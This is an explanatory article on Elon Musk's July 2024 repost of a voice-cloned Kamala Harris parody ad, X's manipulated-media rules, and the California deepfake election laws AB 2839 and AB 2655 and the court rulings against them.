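# Elon Musk's July 2024 repost of an AI voice-cloned Kamala Harris parody ad, and the deepfake laws and lawsuits that followed

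## The video, Musk's repost and X's rule on manipulated media

On 26 July 2024 Elon Musk, the owner of the social media platform X (formerly Twitter), reposted a two-minute video that looked like a campaign ad for Kamala Harris, then vice president of the United States and the likely Democratic candidate for president. The narration, which an AI tool had generated, sounded like Harris and ridiculed her candidacy. Christopher Kohls, the conservative YouTuber who made the video, had labeled it a parody when he uploaded it that morning. Musk's post did not include the label, and it drew about 130 million views in three days. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, said the video should be illegal, and Musk replied that parody is legal in America. In September 2024 California enacted two laws against deceptive election media, which Kohls, X and others challenged in court.

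A deepfake is audio, an image or video made or altered with software so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. This video relied mainly on a voice clone, which is AI-generated speech that sounds like a particular person. A parody label tells viewers that the content is a joke. It can appear in the caption, the description or the picture itself, but a caption is not copied with the video. Kohls's upload on X (the labeled post) and Musk's repost (the unlabeled post) showed the same clip, so a rule can distinguish between them only by the accompanying words or by who posted them.

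### How Kohls made and labeled it

Kohls publishes as "Mr Reagan" on YouTube, Rumble and X. He posted six mock Harris ads with a cloned voice during the 2024 campaign, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment Against AB 2839*, by lawyers for him and his fellow plaintiffs (Chavez-Ochoa, Widmalm-Delphonse and colleagues, 2025). The one Musk reposted was the first. Harris released her first ad on 25 July, days after President Joe Biden gave up his bid for reelection, and Kohls posted his parody the next day. He wrote on YouTube that the real ad was "clean and professional", adding, "So, of course, I had to produce a parody" (ABC10, 2024).

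Kohls kept much of the original ad. 吳 (2024) compared the two versions cut by cut for the Taiwan FactCheck Center in *網傳「民主黨總統提名人賀錦麗的競選影片」*. The official ad runs for 1 minute 19 seconds, and the visuals in the first ten seconds are the same in both versions, except for subtitles that Kohls added. He removed two short passages criticizing Donald Trump, the Republican candidate, and added footage of a 2022 speech in which Harris keeps returning to "the significance of the passage of time". According to The Decoder, he also replaced images of Trump and his running mate, JD Vance, with images of Biden. He kept the "Harris for President" branding.

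The cloned voice runs over all this. It introduces itself as Harris, the candidate "because Joe Biden finally exposed his senility at the debate", and then says, "I am the ultimate diversity hire." Later it describes four years of training under "the ultimate deep state puppet", meaning Biden, and admits to pretending to celebrate Kwanzaa. Authentic clips play between these lines, so some of the embarrassing words really are Harris's, but nothing in the video distinguishes them from the cloned ones.

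Nobody disputes that the voice is synthetic. Two specialists who examined the audio for the Associated Press confirmed that AI had generated much of it. *Video Is NOT Real Campaign Ad Using Kamala Harris' Voice, It's Deepfake* (Payne, 2024) reports that five audio detectors hosted by the University at Buffalo all rated the clip as likely AI-made. Kohls also said the voice was synthetic in a YouTube video on 29 July, in which he added, "what I really want is to drive the left nuts."

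His caption on X read "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY". He also called the video a parody on YouTube, where the page carried the platform's standard notice for altered or synthetic content. The newsletter Indicator pointed out that viewers saw the notice only if they clicked "more" in the description, although Google had promised a prominent label for AI videos on topics such as elections. The video itself contained no notice.

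### Musk's post and its reach

Kohls posted the video at 9:23 a.m. and Musk reposted it at 7:11 that evening, according to *Letter to Elon Musk and X*, a complaint from Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that campaigns for regulation of generative AI. Musk's whole caption was "This is amazing" and a laughing emoji. He had endorsed Trump earlier that month, and his account had the most followers on X.

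The unlabeled post credited the Mr Reagan account, and a user who knew the platform could click through to the original and find the word "PARODY" there. But Swenson (2024) reported for the Associated Press, in *Elon Musk shares video with AI-generated voice of Kamala Harris*, that Musk's caption did not direct users there. Late on Sunday 28 July, Musk pinned Kohls's original post to the top of his profile and made a pun suggesting that parody is no crime, but he left his own post unchanged.

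By then the post had already received most of its views. Swenson reported 123 million that Sunday. Public Citizen counted more than 129 million around noon Eastern time on Monday 29 July, and Payne more than 130 million later that day. Mother Jones' *Election Disinformation From Elon Musk Is Drawing Billions of Views on X* put the figure above 135 million in early August. A later version of the Associated Press story, ABC News' *A parody ad shared by Elon Musk clones Kamala Harris' voice*, described Musk's post as having "far wider reach" than the labeled one. A view on X records that the post appeared on somebody's screen, not that the person played two minutes of video, and one person can account for several views.

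### X's rule, test by test

X's *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* (2023) was in force that July. It opened by banning users from posting faked, doctored or miscontextualized material that "may deceive or confuse people and lead to harm". Most press coverage quoted only this sentence, but the body of the rule was more demanding. For X to act, a post had to contain media that was "significantly and deceptively altered, manipulated, or fabricated", or else share media deceptively or with false context. In either case, the media also had to be likely to cause widespread confusion on public issues, affect public safety or do serious harm. The rule made an exception for satire.

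The first question is whether the clip was significantly and "deceptively" altered. The factors X listed included overdubbed audio that changes the meaning of a recording and the simulation of a real person, "especially through use of artificial intelligence algorithms". That comes close to describing what Kohls did, and since both posts used the same clip, both contained significantly altered media. Whether the alteration was deceptive is harder to decide. All of X's listed factors concerned the file rather than the caption, which suggests that a convincing clone was enough. But a heavily altered recording may not deceive anybody if it is obviously a joke, and on that view, what viewers were likely to believe already matters at this stage.

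The two posts differ on false context, though less clearly than criticism of Musk implied. Kohls's caption gave true context, while Musk's gave almost none. The criterion broadly covered any context that "could result in confusion", but X's examples were all active misstatements: fiction presented as fact, a false source or date, and a misquotation. X also said it would leave alone media shared with commentary or opinion, provided the commentary made no misleading claim about it. Musk's "This is amazing" is an opinion, and his laughing emoji, if anything, suggests a joke. His omission of the label, which nearly everyone complained about, therefore fits the criterion only on its widest reading. Robert Weissman, the co-president of Public Citizen who signed its letter, argued that the video met the criterion anyway because it laid invented words over real footage from Harris's campaign. That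 argument concerns the clip itself, so it applies equally to Kohls's post.

X's rule also had a harm requirement. The specific harms it listed included threats to physical safety, mass violence, stalking and voter suppression. The mock ad, in which the candidate insults herself, contained no call to stay home on election day, so the case for a violation had to rest on "widespread confusion on public issues". Weissman thought such confusion was likely and consequential because the lines repeated what Harris's opponents were already saying about her. He added that the more exaggerated statements come late, when many viewers have left. But in the transcript that 吳 printed, the remark about Biden's senility is in the first sentence, and "ultimate diversity hire" follows two sentences later.

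Satire was "generally" not a violation, provided it did not cause "significant confusion about the authenticity of the media". The proviso did not mention labels, which mattered only because they make confusion less likely. In principle, a parody could comply without a label if the joke was plain enough, or break the rule despite having one if enough people missed it. Some accounts read a label requirement into the rule that the text did not contain. Leiden University's *Does Elon Musk have to abide by his own code of conduct*, which reports the views of the law professor Gerrit-Jan Zwenne, describes such content as allowed when it comes with a clear disclaimer, and concludes that Musk's post broke the rule because it had none.

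On this reading, the labeled post was fairly safe. Public Citizen still wanted X to take down both posts, arguing that a notice in the accompanying text does not make up for the lack of one in the video itself. That seems a strained interpretation of the rule, since X said it would assess "the context provided alongside media". But the practical concern was sound, because Musk's repost had just spread the clip to a vastly larger audience without its caption. Public Citizen also argued that Musk could not fix his post by explaining the joke two days later, which is surely right for everyone who had already scrolled past it.

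For the unlabeled post, then, everything came down to a question of fact. Did people take it for real?

### Whether anyone was fooled

The people the Associated Press asked disagreed about whether the video would fool viewers. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, called the cloned voice "very good" but thought that "most people won't believe it is VP Harris' voice". He worried that the words were more powerful in her voice, even for listeners who knew it was fake. Weissman was "certain that most people looking at it don't assume it's a joke." Neither offered data. Coverage tended to group Farid with Musk's critics, but while he agreed with them that the clip was altered, he disagreed that it confused people.

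The Council on Foreign Relations' *Deepfake of Kamala Harris Reups Questions on Tech's Self-Regulation* (2024) says Musk "ostensibly violated" X's terms by leaving out both the parody label and the fact that AI had made the voice. It names Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota among the lawmakers whom the video angered, and describes them as using the moment to press for tougher regulation, though their wanting a law does not show that Musk broke X's terms.

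Some writers with no particular fondness for Musk disagreed. Platformer's *Welcome to the shitpost election* found it "fairly self-evident that the video is a parody", and grouped it with the invented story about Vance and a couch that was popular among Democrats that month. It argued that such jokes, unlike older political lies, are not designed to be believed, though the people sharing them would not mind if somebody did believe them. Indicator called the clip "more meme than misinformation" and doubted that anyone had believed it, or at least anyone whom a warning label would have reached. Kohls said the parody was obvious with or without a label.

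There is some evidence, though thin, that viewers thought the video was real. ABC10 published a fact check after some commenters asked whether it was real or AI-made, which shows only that they were unsure. The Taiwanese fact check reports that the clip spread from English to Chinese-language social media, where people mistook it for Harris's official ad. Those viewers were less familiar with the American jokes that reveal the parody, and they often saw copies made from other copies.

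None of these accounts draws on a survey of people who saw Musk's post, or on an experiment that showed the clip to some people with the label and to others without it. With an audience this size, even a low rate of error would mean many people were confused, and X had never said whether "significant" confusion meant a large share of viewers or a large number of them. Musk's post plainly met the rule's alteration test, at least as X spelled out its factors, but nobody has shown the confusion that the rule also required. The evidence supports little more than "apparent violation", the phrase many newsrooms used.

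### What X did about it

If X had found that the post broke its rule, it could have responded in several ways. The rule required deletion in "high-severity" cases. In less severe cases, X could label the post, show a warning before people shared it, reduce its visibility, or turn off likes, replies and reposts. It could also lock or suspend accounts that kept spreading harmful material. Public Citizen asked X to delete the post or, failing that, to label it and limit its visibility and sharing. There is no sign that X did any of these things. In a report by the news agency AFP, carried by the Jamaica Observer (2024), Nora Benavidez, a lawyer at the watchdog group Free Press, said Musk was indifferent to the rules of the road because "he bought the road". X did not answer AFP's request for comment.

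X was still labeling manipulated videos around the time of Musk's repost. About a week later, an account that copies Trump's posts onto X shared a different clip, edited so that Harris seemed unable to finish a sentence. A Mother Jones reporter asked X about it on a Sunday, when it had about 620,000 views, and by Monday X had labeled it "manipulated media". This is only one comparison, and the clips differed in that the second was not a parody and Trump's campaign insisted it was authentic.

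That left Community Notes, the system in which users write corrections and X displays one once enough raters who usually disagree with each other have found it helpful. Contributors began proposing notes within hours, and an independent archive preserves two of them. At 07:30 UTC on 27 July, one contributor argued against any correction in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2024), calling the video "CLEAR SATIRE" that an average adult should recognize within a few seconds. Eighteen minutes later, another contributor proposed a two-sentence correction in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2024), saying that the video was satirical, as its original poster had mentioned, and that it used AI to replicate Harris, with a link to Kohls's post.

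The two contributors agreed that the video was satire but disagreed about whether readers needed a note saying so. This was a problem because the system depends on agreement across camps. Indicator said no note appeared on Musk's post because the proposed notes were "a partisan food fight." In any case, more than 90 percent of proposed notes never go public, according to a study reported by Fortune (2025). Musk's ownership of X may have played no part at this stage, since raters decide the outcome. It is more relevant to the labels and limits that X's staff could have imposed on their employer's post.

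No note was visible on Sunday 28 July, when Swenson checked, or in the Associated Press's update the next day. In August the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that X was then fighting in court, examined 50 of Musk's election posts from January to July that fact-checkers had rated false or misleading, and found no notes on any of them. Engadget's *Anti-hate group says Elon Musk continues to peddle election falsehoods on X* (2024) confirms that the Harris video was among them. The center later counted 87 such posts in 2024, none with a note. Users kept rating the proposed note about AI until 5 November, election day, so it could conceivably have appeared very late, but there is no evidence that it did, and by then the audience would have lost interest months earlier.

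X has since merged its manipulated-media policy into a broader one, *Authenticity* (2025), which altered media violates only if it is "shared as authentic". The new policy replaces the exception for memes and satire with permission to share manipulated media "in non-deceptive ways". It no longer lists labels among the penalties, which range from reduced reach to suspension. In its *California Terms of Service Report*, X told the state that it had merged the old policies "without removing or changing any current policy language". The new policy's April 2025 text differs from the old one, so either that description was imprecise or X edited the policy again afterwards.

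The change makes no difference to Kohls's post, because he labeled the ad "PARODY" in the caption and so did not share it as authentic. Musk's post has become easier to defend. His critics would now have to show that he presented the ad as genuine by writing "This is amazing" with a laughing face, whereas under the old text they could argue from the cloned voice and its likely effect. X has not introduced a general duty to disclose AI-made material either. Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* describes a disclosure requirement that X announced in March 2026, but it applies to war footage from users whom X pays and does not cover a politician's cloned voice in a campaign ad.

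## Newsom's response and the California law against distributors

On 28 July, two days after Musk's post, Newsom wrote on X that manipulating a voice in such an ad "should be illegal". Musk replied that he had consulted a "renowned world authority", a professor whose name is a crude pun, and had learned that "parody is legal in America". Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by lawyers for Kohls, quotes the reply. As far as California's election code went, Musk was right that day, because the state's existing law on deceptive media about candidates applied only in the last 60 days before an election, and this one was 100 days away.

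On 17 September Newsom signed AB 2839, which let people sue distributors of deceptive election media, and AB 2655, which put duties on large platforms. According to Kohls's lawyers, Newsom called the Harris video illegal under the new laws. He also signed AB 2355, which requires political committees to disclose AI-generated or substantially altered material in their ads (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Political advertisements*, 2024).

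### Whether the video prompted the bills

Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, who heard the challenges in Sacramento, wrote in his *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) that the legislature enacted AB 2839 in response to Kohls's videos and other deepfakes. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website that also sued, said that after Newsom posted, the legislature "heard the call".

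The dates do not support this, because both bills were introduced more than five months before the video. AB 2655 was introduced on 14 February 2024, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2655* (2024), and AB 2839 the next day. *AB 2839* (2024), a fact sheet from the office of Gail Pellerin, the Assembly member who wrote the bill, lists robocalls, mailers and TV ads among the bill's targets. The Assembly passed AB 2839 in May, and a Senate committee took up both bills on 2 July.

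The legislature's changes to the bill after the video are more awkward for the state. The 3 July version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2839* (2024) exempted satire and parody outright. Its definitions of the ads and other election communications it covered listed television, radio, telephone, text messages and print, but not the internet. Legislators amended it on 15 and 23 August, according to Plural Policy's (2024) list of versions. The text Newsom signed covers material "distributed through the internet", exempts parody only if it has a prescribed label, and forbids people to republish parody without that label. An urgency clause brought the law into force at once.

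Kohls's lawyers say the legislature dropped the outright exemption in coordination with Newsom's office. They offer no document to prove it, and the approaching election would be enough to explain the urgency clause. But the July bill probably would not have applied to either post, and the September law could. Mendez was wrong about the bill's origin, but he may have been right about why its final wording fitted Kohls so closely.

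### What AB 2839 prohibited

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2839* (2024) applied to any "person, committee, or other entity", including individuals with YouTube channels as well as campaigns. It imposed no liability on an "interactive computer service", a federal term that includes social media platforms, so a viewer could sue Musk over a post but could not sue X. Broadcasters and news publications had their own exemptions, most of which required them to tell the audience that the material was not authentic.

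To violate the law, a distributor had to act knowingly and "with malice", which the law defined as knowing that the content was false or recklessly disregarding the truth. It did not require an intent to deceive. The malice requirement protected people who passed on a deepfake they believed, but not people who made one as a joke, because anyone who writes lines for a cloned voice knows that the real person never spoke them.

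Materially deceptive content meant audio or visual media that someone had intentionally created or modified by digital means, so that it "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". Minor edits such as brightness changes did not count. If the media falsely showed a candidate doing or saying something, it also had to be "reasonably likely to harm the reputation or electoral prospects of a candidate", but nobody had to prove actual harm. Other clauses covered elected officials, election officials and voting equipment, mainly where a fake was likely to undermine confidence in a result.

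The prohibition ran for 120 days before any election in California. For fakes about election officials and voting equipment, it continued for 60 days afterwards.

Candidates, committees and election officials could sue under the law, as could any "recipient", which included everyone who saw or heard the material. Plaintiffs could seek damages or an order stopping distribution. Courts had to give the cases priority, and plaintiffs who won recovered legal fees. The main protection for defendants was the requirement of clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

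Parody was exempt only if it included the sentence "This ____ has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody", with the blank filled by "image", "audio" or "video". In a video, the sentence had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. An audio recording had to include it at the beginning and end, and every two minutes in between.

### How the law would have treated the two posts

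Kohls and Musk posted the video 102 days before the 5 November election, within the law's 120-day window, which opened on 8 July. But the law took effect only on 17 September, so it did not apply to their July posts. A plaintiff might have argued that leaving the video up after the law took effect was also distribution.

A plaintiff could have proved most of the elements easily. Harris was a candidate, Kohls knew the voice was synthetic, and a video in which she ridicules herself could plausibly hurt her reputation. As with X's rule, the difficulty is whether a reasonable person would have thought the clip was real. If not, the law did not cover it and Kohls needed no label. Otherwise, his label did not comply, because the law required a specific sentence in the video itself and he had only written "PARODY" in the caption.

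Under the law, it therefore mattered little that Kohls had labeled the video a parody in his caption and Musk had not, which was the main criticism of Musk. Both posts contained the same clip, and neither had the on-screen notice. Kohls's caption might have helped persuade a judge that reasonable viewers would recognize the parody, but even that is doubtful, because the law's definition concerned how the media itself would appear.

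Musk would also have faced the ban on knowingly republishing parody without the required disclosure, and breaching that ban counted as evidence of intent. He could have denied malice by claiming he thought the voice was really Harris's, but that would have been hard to believe given his laughing emoji and his credit to the Mr Reagan account.

### The injunction of October 2024

Kohls sued on the day Newsom signed the bills and asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks a law while the case against it continues. The state did not dispute his standing, or right to bring the case, though that issue later decided the Minnesota litigation. Mendez ruled for him on 2 October without oral argument.

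Kohls had brought a facial challenge, a claim that a law is invalid in general and not only as applied to the person suing. In a free speech case, such a challenge succeeds if the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. Mendez thought AB 2839 would cover a great deal of legitimate political speech. One of his examples, AI-generated estimates of voter turnout, is weak because the law covered false depictions of people and voting equipment, and an estimate depicts neither. His parody example is stronger because the label rule showed that the legislature expected the law to cover parody.

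The judge classified the law as content-based because it applied only to speech about elections and permitted or prohibited that speech based on whether it was true. Courts apply strict scrutiny to such laws, so the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. California first argued that the First Amendment did not protect this speech because the law, much like defamation law, punished only knowing falsehoods that cause real harm.

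Mendez answered that defamation requires actual harm to a reputation, whereas AB 2839 required only likely harm and extended to a candidate's "electoral prospects", which a fake can damage without defaming anyone. He also held that the law did not fit the exceptions recognized in *United States v. Alvarez*, the 2012 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on lying about military medals. The justices accepted that the government may punish some lies, such as false statements to officials or impersonation of a government officer, but Mendez found that none of their examples resembled general damage to "electoral integrity".

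The judge also cited *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the 1964 case on press criticism of officials, for the principle that the Constitution protects even deliberate lies about the government. *Sullivan* bars libel suits on behalf of the government as an institution, but a public official can still sue over a defamatory statement if the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. AB 2839 used almost the same test for malice. This similarity does not save the law, which still did not require actual harm, but it makes the state's comparison with defamation more plausible than the October order suggests.

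EPIC, a privacy group, later offered the court a different comparison in its *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025), likening AB 2839 to laws against impersonating officials and using a person's likeness without permission. This comparison seems more promising, because a voice clone uses someone's identity and impersonation was already among the lies that *Alvarez* left open to punishment. But EPIC conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly" than those laws, and Mendez quoted the concession.

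### Counter-speech and the compulsory label

Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in fair elections, but the law failed strict scrutiny because he thought the state had less restrictive options. People harmed by a deepfake can already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement. Above all, others can reply to it. Courts call this counter-speech and prefer it to suppression, especially in politics.

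The state's best argument was that replies to deepfakes come too late. Its expert testified in the later stage of the case that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too quickly for governments to counteract. An expert for the plaintiffs pointed to Community Notes and Grok, X's chatbot, as corrections that already work at scale. Mendez sided with the plaintiffs, largely because strict scrutiny required the state to show that the alternatives would fail.

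Musk's post gives weak support to that conclusion, since no note is known to have appeared on it and newspapers explained it only after most of the audience had seen it. But perhaps few viewers believed the clip, in which case the slow counter-speech was hardly needed. A fake recording released the night before a vote would be a much harder test of the theory, and the passage Mendez quoted from a 1927 Supreme Court opinion recommends more speech only "if there be time".

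The parody label raised a separate problem of compelled speech, where the government makes people say things they would rather not say. Kohls complained that a label in letters as large as the largest text in his video would fill the screen. Mendez agreed that such a notice "drowns out" the joke. He held that the rule would fail even under the more lenient standards courts use for commercial warnings and some political disclosures.

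California argued for treating the label like the disclosures that campaign finance law requires, which tell voters who paid for an ad. This argument suits the bill's original targets better than Kohls. Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that works on election law, praised the bill in its April 2024 letter, *CLC Support for AB 2839 (Pellerin), Relating to Elections*, for limiting deepfakes "in political campaign ads and independent expenditures". The group supported the state again in court in June 2025. AB 2839 used much the same label for paid ads, where it tells voters something about a campaign's message, and for comedians' sketches, which it interrupts.

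In October, Mendez left one provision in force, the spoken disclosure requirement for audio-only media. Neither side had raised it, but he found a short notice at the start, at the end and every two minutes reasonable on its face. It is hard to see what was left to enforce, because the disclosure was a condition for escaping the prohibition he had just blocked. The requirement did not affect Kohls's ad, which was a video.

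### The judgment of August 2025

California did not appeal the injunction, according to Kohls's lawyers, although California Insider's *Newsom 'Confident' Deepfake Law Will Be Upheld After Judge Strikes It Down* had reported that the state would. The case went on to summary judgment, in which a judge decides without a trial because the important facts are not in dispute. By then The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, a California lawyer who comments on politics online, had joined Kohls as plaintiffs.

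On 29 August 2025 Mendez ruled for all three and struck down the law in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), although he found a real risk to elections. He took the state's evidence more seriously this time. It included the robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary in which a fake Biden told people not to vote, and research suggesting that deepfakes can affect turnout and trust.

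Mendez's most important addition was a finding of viewpoint discrimination. AB 2839 punished deepfakes that harmed a candidate but not those that made a candidate look good. He held that a law with this defect is invalid in every application, so he no longer had to weigh its good uses against its bad ones. One could reply that defamation law is similarly one-sided, since nobody can sue over a flattering lie, but Mendez did not address that comparison. He also found that the law discriminated between speakers, because it set easier rules for candidates and broadcasters than for everyone else.

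Mendez also objected to how many people could sue. Only the injured person can sue for defamation, but AB 2839 let any viewer sue, which he thought would invite malicious suits. The state offered little defense of this provision. Its own older law lets only the candidate whose voice or likeness appears bring a case, which shows that the state could have done without the broader rule.

Mendez also held the law unconstitutionally vague. Whether a video harms a candidate's prospects depends on who watches it. A fake speech in favor of open borders, for example, might please a candidate's supporters and repel everyone else. At the hearing Mendez asked the state's lawyer whether AB 2839 covered the Harris parody, and the lawyer took no position. Newsom had said this video should be illegal, and at the injunction stage the state had argued that a voter could have thought it was real. The state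 now also argued that the plaintiffs' parodies fell outside the law because they did not purport to be authentic. It had not settled on an answer after a year of litigation, so Kohls could hardly have known before posting whether the law covered his video.

In a last attempt to save the parody exemption, California offered to drop the rule about letter size. Mendez refused, reasoning that a smaller label would still single out satire while more harmful fakes would need no label at all. Under the law as written, fakes that were not satire generally needed no label because they were illegal, so his reasoning is persuasive only if the main prohibition has already been struck down. Mendez also struck down the audio rule, partly because it appeared in the section on candidates who portray themselves.

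Mendez suggested that a valid law might ban false statements about when, where or how to vote, or might limit lawsuits to candidates actually harmed by unprotected false speech. The first option would have covered a robocall with a false polling date. It is not clear that either would have covered the Harris video. The video gave no voting instructions, and Harris would have had to challenge it as defamation.

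The permanent injunction is narrower than the court's reasoning. It stops the attorney general, the secretary of state and those acting with them from enforcing AB 2839 "against the named Plaintiffs", who are Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert. Musk is not among them. By its terms, the order also does not bind a private viewer who sues, although the viewer would have to explain why another court should reach a different result.

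Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), which the plaintiffs' lawyers filed in March, confirms that California did not appeal the AB 2839 decision either and that the pending appeal concerns AB 2655. No higher court has therefore reviewed Mendez's reasoning on AB 2839. However, a federal judge in Hawaii blocked a similar law in January 2026 and also considered counter-speech a workable alternative.

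In February 2025, while the case was still going on, Pellerin introduced AB 502 to rewrite the law. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 502 (Pellerin)*, the bill responds to the injunction and would clarify the disclosure, let fewer people sue and widen the exception for satire. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the First Amendment Coalition, two free speech groups, opposed it anyway. LegiScan's *CA AB502* (2026) records that the bill passed the Senate by 30 votes to 9 and the Assembly by 61 to 17 in August 2026.

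## The California law that made platforms remove or label deepfakes

AB 2655 required platforms such as X to remove or label posts like Kohls's and Musk's once somebody reported them. It put no duty on the two men themselves, whereas AB 2839 exempted platforms and let people sue whoever distributed a deepfake. AB 2655 took effect on 1 January 2025, after the 2024 election, and the state agreed not to enforce it while the lawsuits over it were pending.

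### What a report set in motion

The law covered any public website or app, including social networks, video sites, advertising networks and search engines, that had at least one million California users in the previous 12 months. *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), which reprints the law, confirms that X qualified. Rumble did too, but Trump's network, Truth Social, was too small, according to Alliance Defending Freedom.

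Each platform had to give California residents an easy way to report deceptive election content. Within 36 hours of a report, it had to tell the person what it had or had not done, and within 72 hours it had to remove or label the post if the law required that. The reply only had to describe "any action taken or not taken", so a platform could presumably say that it was still reviewing the post. Alliance Defending Freedom argues instead that a platform has to decide before it can reply, which would make the 72-hour deadline irrelevant.

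The law used nearly the same definition of materially deceptive content as AB 2839. It required platforms to remove fakes of candidates for president, vice president, Congress or state office that met AB 2839's test of likely harm, and fakes of elections officials and elected officials that were likely to undermine confidence in an election result. A platform had to remove a fake only if it knew that the content met these conditions or recklessly disregarded the fact. The removal period, like AB 2839's, covered the 120 days before an election, and 60 more days afterwards for fakes of elections officials.

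The labeling duty began earlier than the removal duty, six months before the election. It applied to the same kinds of fakes if users posted them outside the removal period, and to deceptive ads and election messages that the removal duty did not cover, such as a doctored picture of a voting machine. The label had to say that the image, audio or video "has been manipulated and is not authentic" and link to an explanation. After removing something, a platform also had to find and remove "identical or substantially similar" content.

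The law exempted "satire or parody" without defining either term. Unlike AB 2839, it did not require labels on parodies. It exempted news outlets and broadcasters much as AB 2839 did, and it let candidates post labeled fakes of themselves.

Any Californian could report a post, but the law limited who could sue. Candidates, elected officials and elections officials could sue if they had reported a post and the platform missed a deadline or made a decision they disagreed with. The attorney general, district attorneys and city attorneys could also sue. Plaintiffs needed clear and convincing evidence, and they could obtain only a court order or similar relief, not damages. The law did not let anyone sue over a post that a platform had wrongly removed.

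### Musk's post under the procedure

If AB 2655 had been in force in July 2024, Musk's post would have fallen within the removal period. Critics complained that Musk had left off a label, but the law would have required X to delete the post rather than label it. If he had posted it three weeks earlier, the law could have required a label at most.

Deletion might also have come too late. Musk posted at 7:11 on a Friday evening. If a Californian had reported the post immediately, X would have had to reply by Sunday morning but could have left the post up until Monday evening, after most of its audience had seen it.

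X would first have had to decide whether the satire exemption applied. The exemption covered content that "constitutes satire or parody" and did not mention captions, so labeled and unlabeled posts of the same clip should have received the same treatment. The state seems to have disagreed. According to *Plaintiffs' Response to Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment on AB 2655* (2025), it emphasized that the video had reappeared without its parody disclaimer. This makes some sense, because a caption affects what a reasonable person believes. But if X had removed Musk's copy as a deepfake, the duty to remove identical content would have put Kohls's labeled original at risk too.

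If X had decided that its owner's post was parody and left it up, Harris could have reported it and sued. Newsom could have done the same, because the law did not require the official who sued to be the person in the deepfake.

### Who sued and why

Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert challenged AB 2655 as well as AB 2839. X Corp., the company that runs X, sued over AB 2655 on 14 November 2024, and Rumble followed on 27 November. All the claims came before Mendez.

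The people who made or shared political jokes feared that platforms would delete their posts. Rickert said she had wanted to repost the Harris parody but held back because of AB 2655. That law would not have penalized her, but she could have been taken to court under AB 2839.

Rumble objected to policing its users' political speech. It had stopped operating in Brazil and France after their governments demanded removals, and it did not label posts because it did not want to express a view on them. Its staff review videos by hand, and users upload about 12,000 hours of video a day.

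X Corp. emphasized that its users had filed more than 224 million reports in the first half of 2024 and that some videos were hard to judge under the law. One of its examples was "Beat Biden", a Republican National Committee video of imagined disasters in a second Biden term, which was openly labeled as AI-generated. A legislative analysis of the bill had cited it as election misinformation. Another example was a five-second clip from Harris's campaign account that cut JD Vance off just before he reversed the meaning of his sentence. Every word was authentic, so it is unclear whether the law applied.

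Some claims about the burden were inflated. Mendez accepted that at least 866 people would count as candidates in the 2026 elections, but X Corp.'s breakdown of that figure includes 539 county and city clerks, whom the law classed as elections officials, leaving about 330 candidates. The plaintiffs had a stronger argument about incentives, since a platform could be sued for removing too little but never for removing too much. Still, the worst outcome under the law was legal costs and an order to take a post down, so platforms had less reason to delete posts than they would under a law with damages.

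### Why Section 230 overrode the law

The platforms won under Section 230, a federal statute, rather than on free speech grounds. Under Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, no provider or user of an online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. A newspaper can be liable for a defamatory letter it prints, but a platform generally is not liable for a defamatory post by a user. Section 230 also bars claims and liability under inconsistent state laws. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so it overrides those state laws, a principle lawyers call preemption.

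A California Senate committee predicted a Section 230 challenge to the bill. The bill originally included a sentence preserving platforms' Section 230 rights, but legislators deleted it within weeks.

Courts in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes California, apply Section 230 when three conditions are met. The defendant must provide or use an interactive computer service, the content must come from somebody else, and the claim must treat the defendant as the publisher of that content. X and Rumble provide such services and their users supply the posts, so the dispute was over the third condition. Courts decide it by looking at where the legal duty comes from and what the platform would have to do to comply. If a platform breaks a promise to a user, for example, the duty comes from the promise, and Section 230 may not protect the platform.

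Mendez ruled from the bench on 5 August 2025 that AB 2655 treated platforms as publishers, because deciding whether to take down a post is a central part of publishing. He compared adding a label to editing, since it changes how the post appears. The reporting system existed only to trigger removal and labeling, so it failed along with those requirements.

Mendez also gave a less convincing reason for rejecting the reporting system. Another part of Section 230 protects platforms that give people technical means to restrict objectionable material, and he thought AB 2655 conflicted with it because the state could sue a platform whose reporting tool it considered inadequate. But that provision protects "any action taken" to supply such tools, and a platform that supplies none has taken no action. The ruling hardly depends on this point, since Section 230's main rule already blocks the removal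 and labeling requirements.

Musk's ownership of X would probably not have changed the analysis for his post, because Kohls had supplied the clip. Section 230 might also have given Musk a personal defense against a suit under AB 2839, since it protects a "user" as well as a provider and he had added only three words and an emoji. That question did not arise in the case because Musk was not a party.

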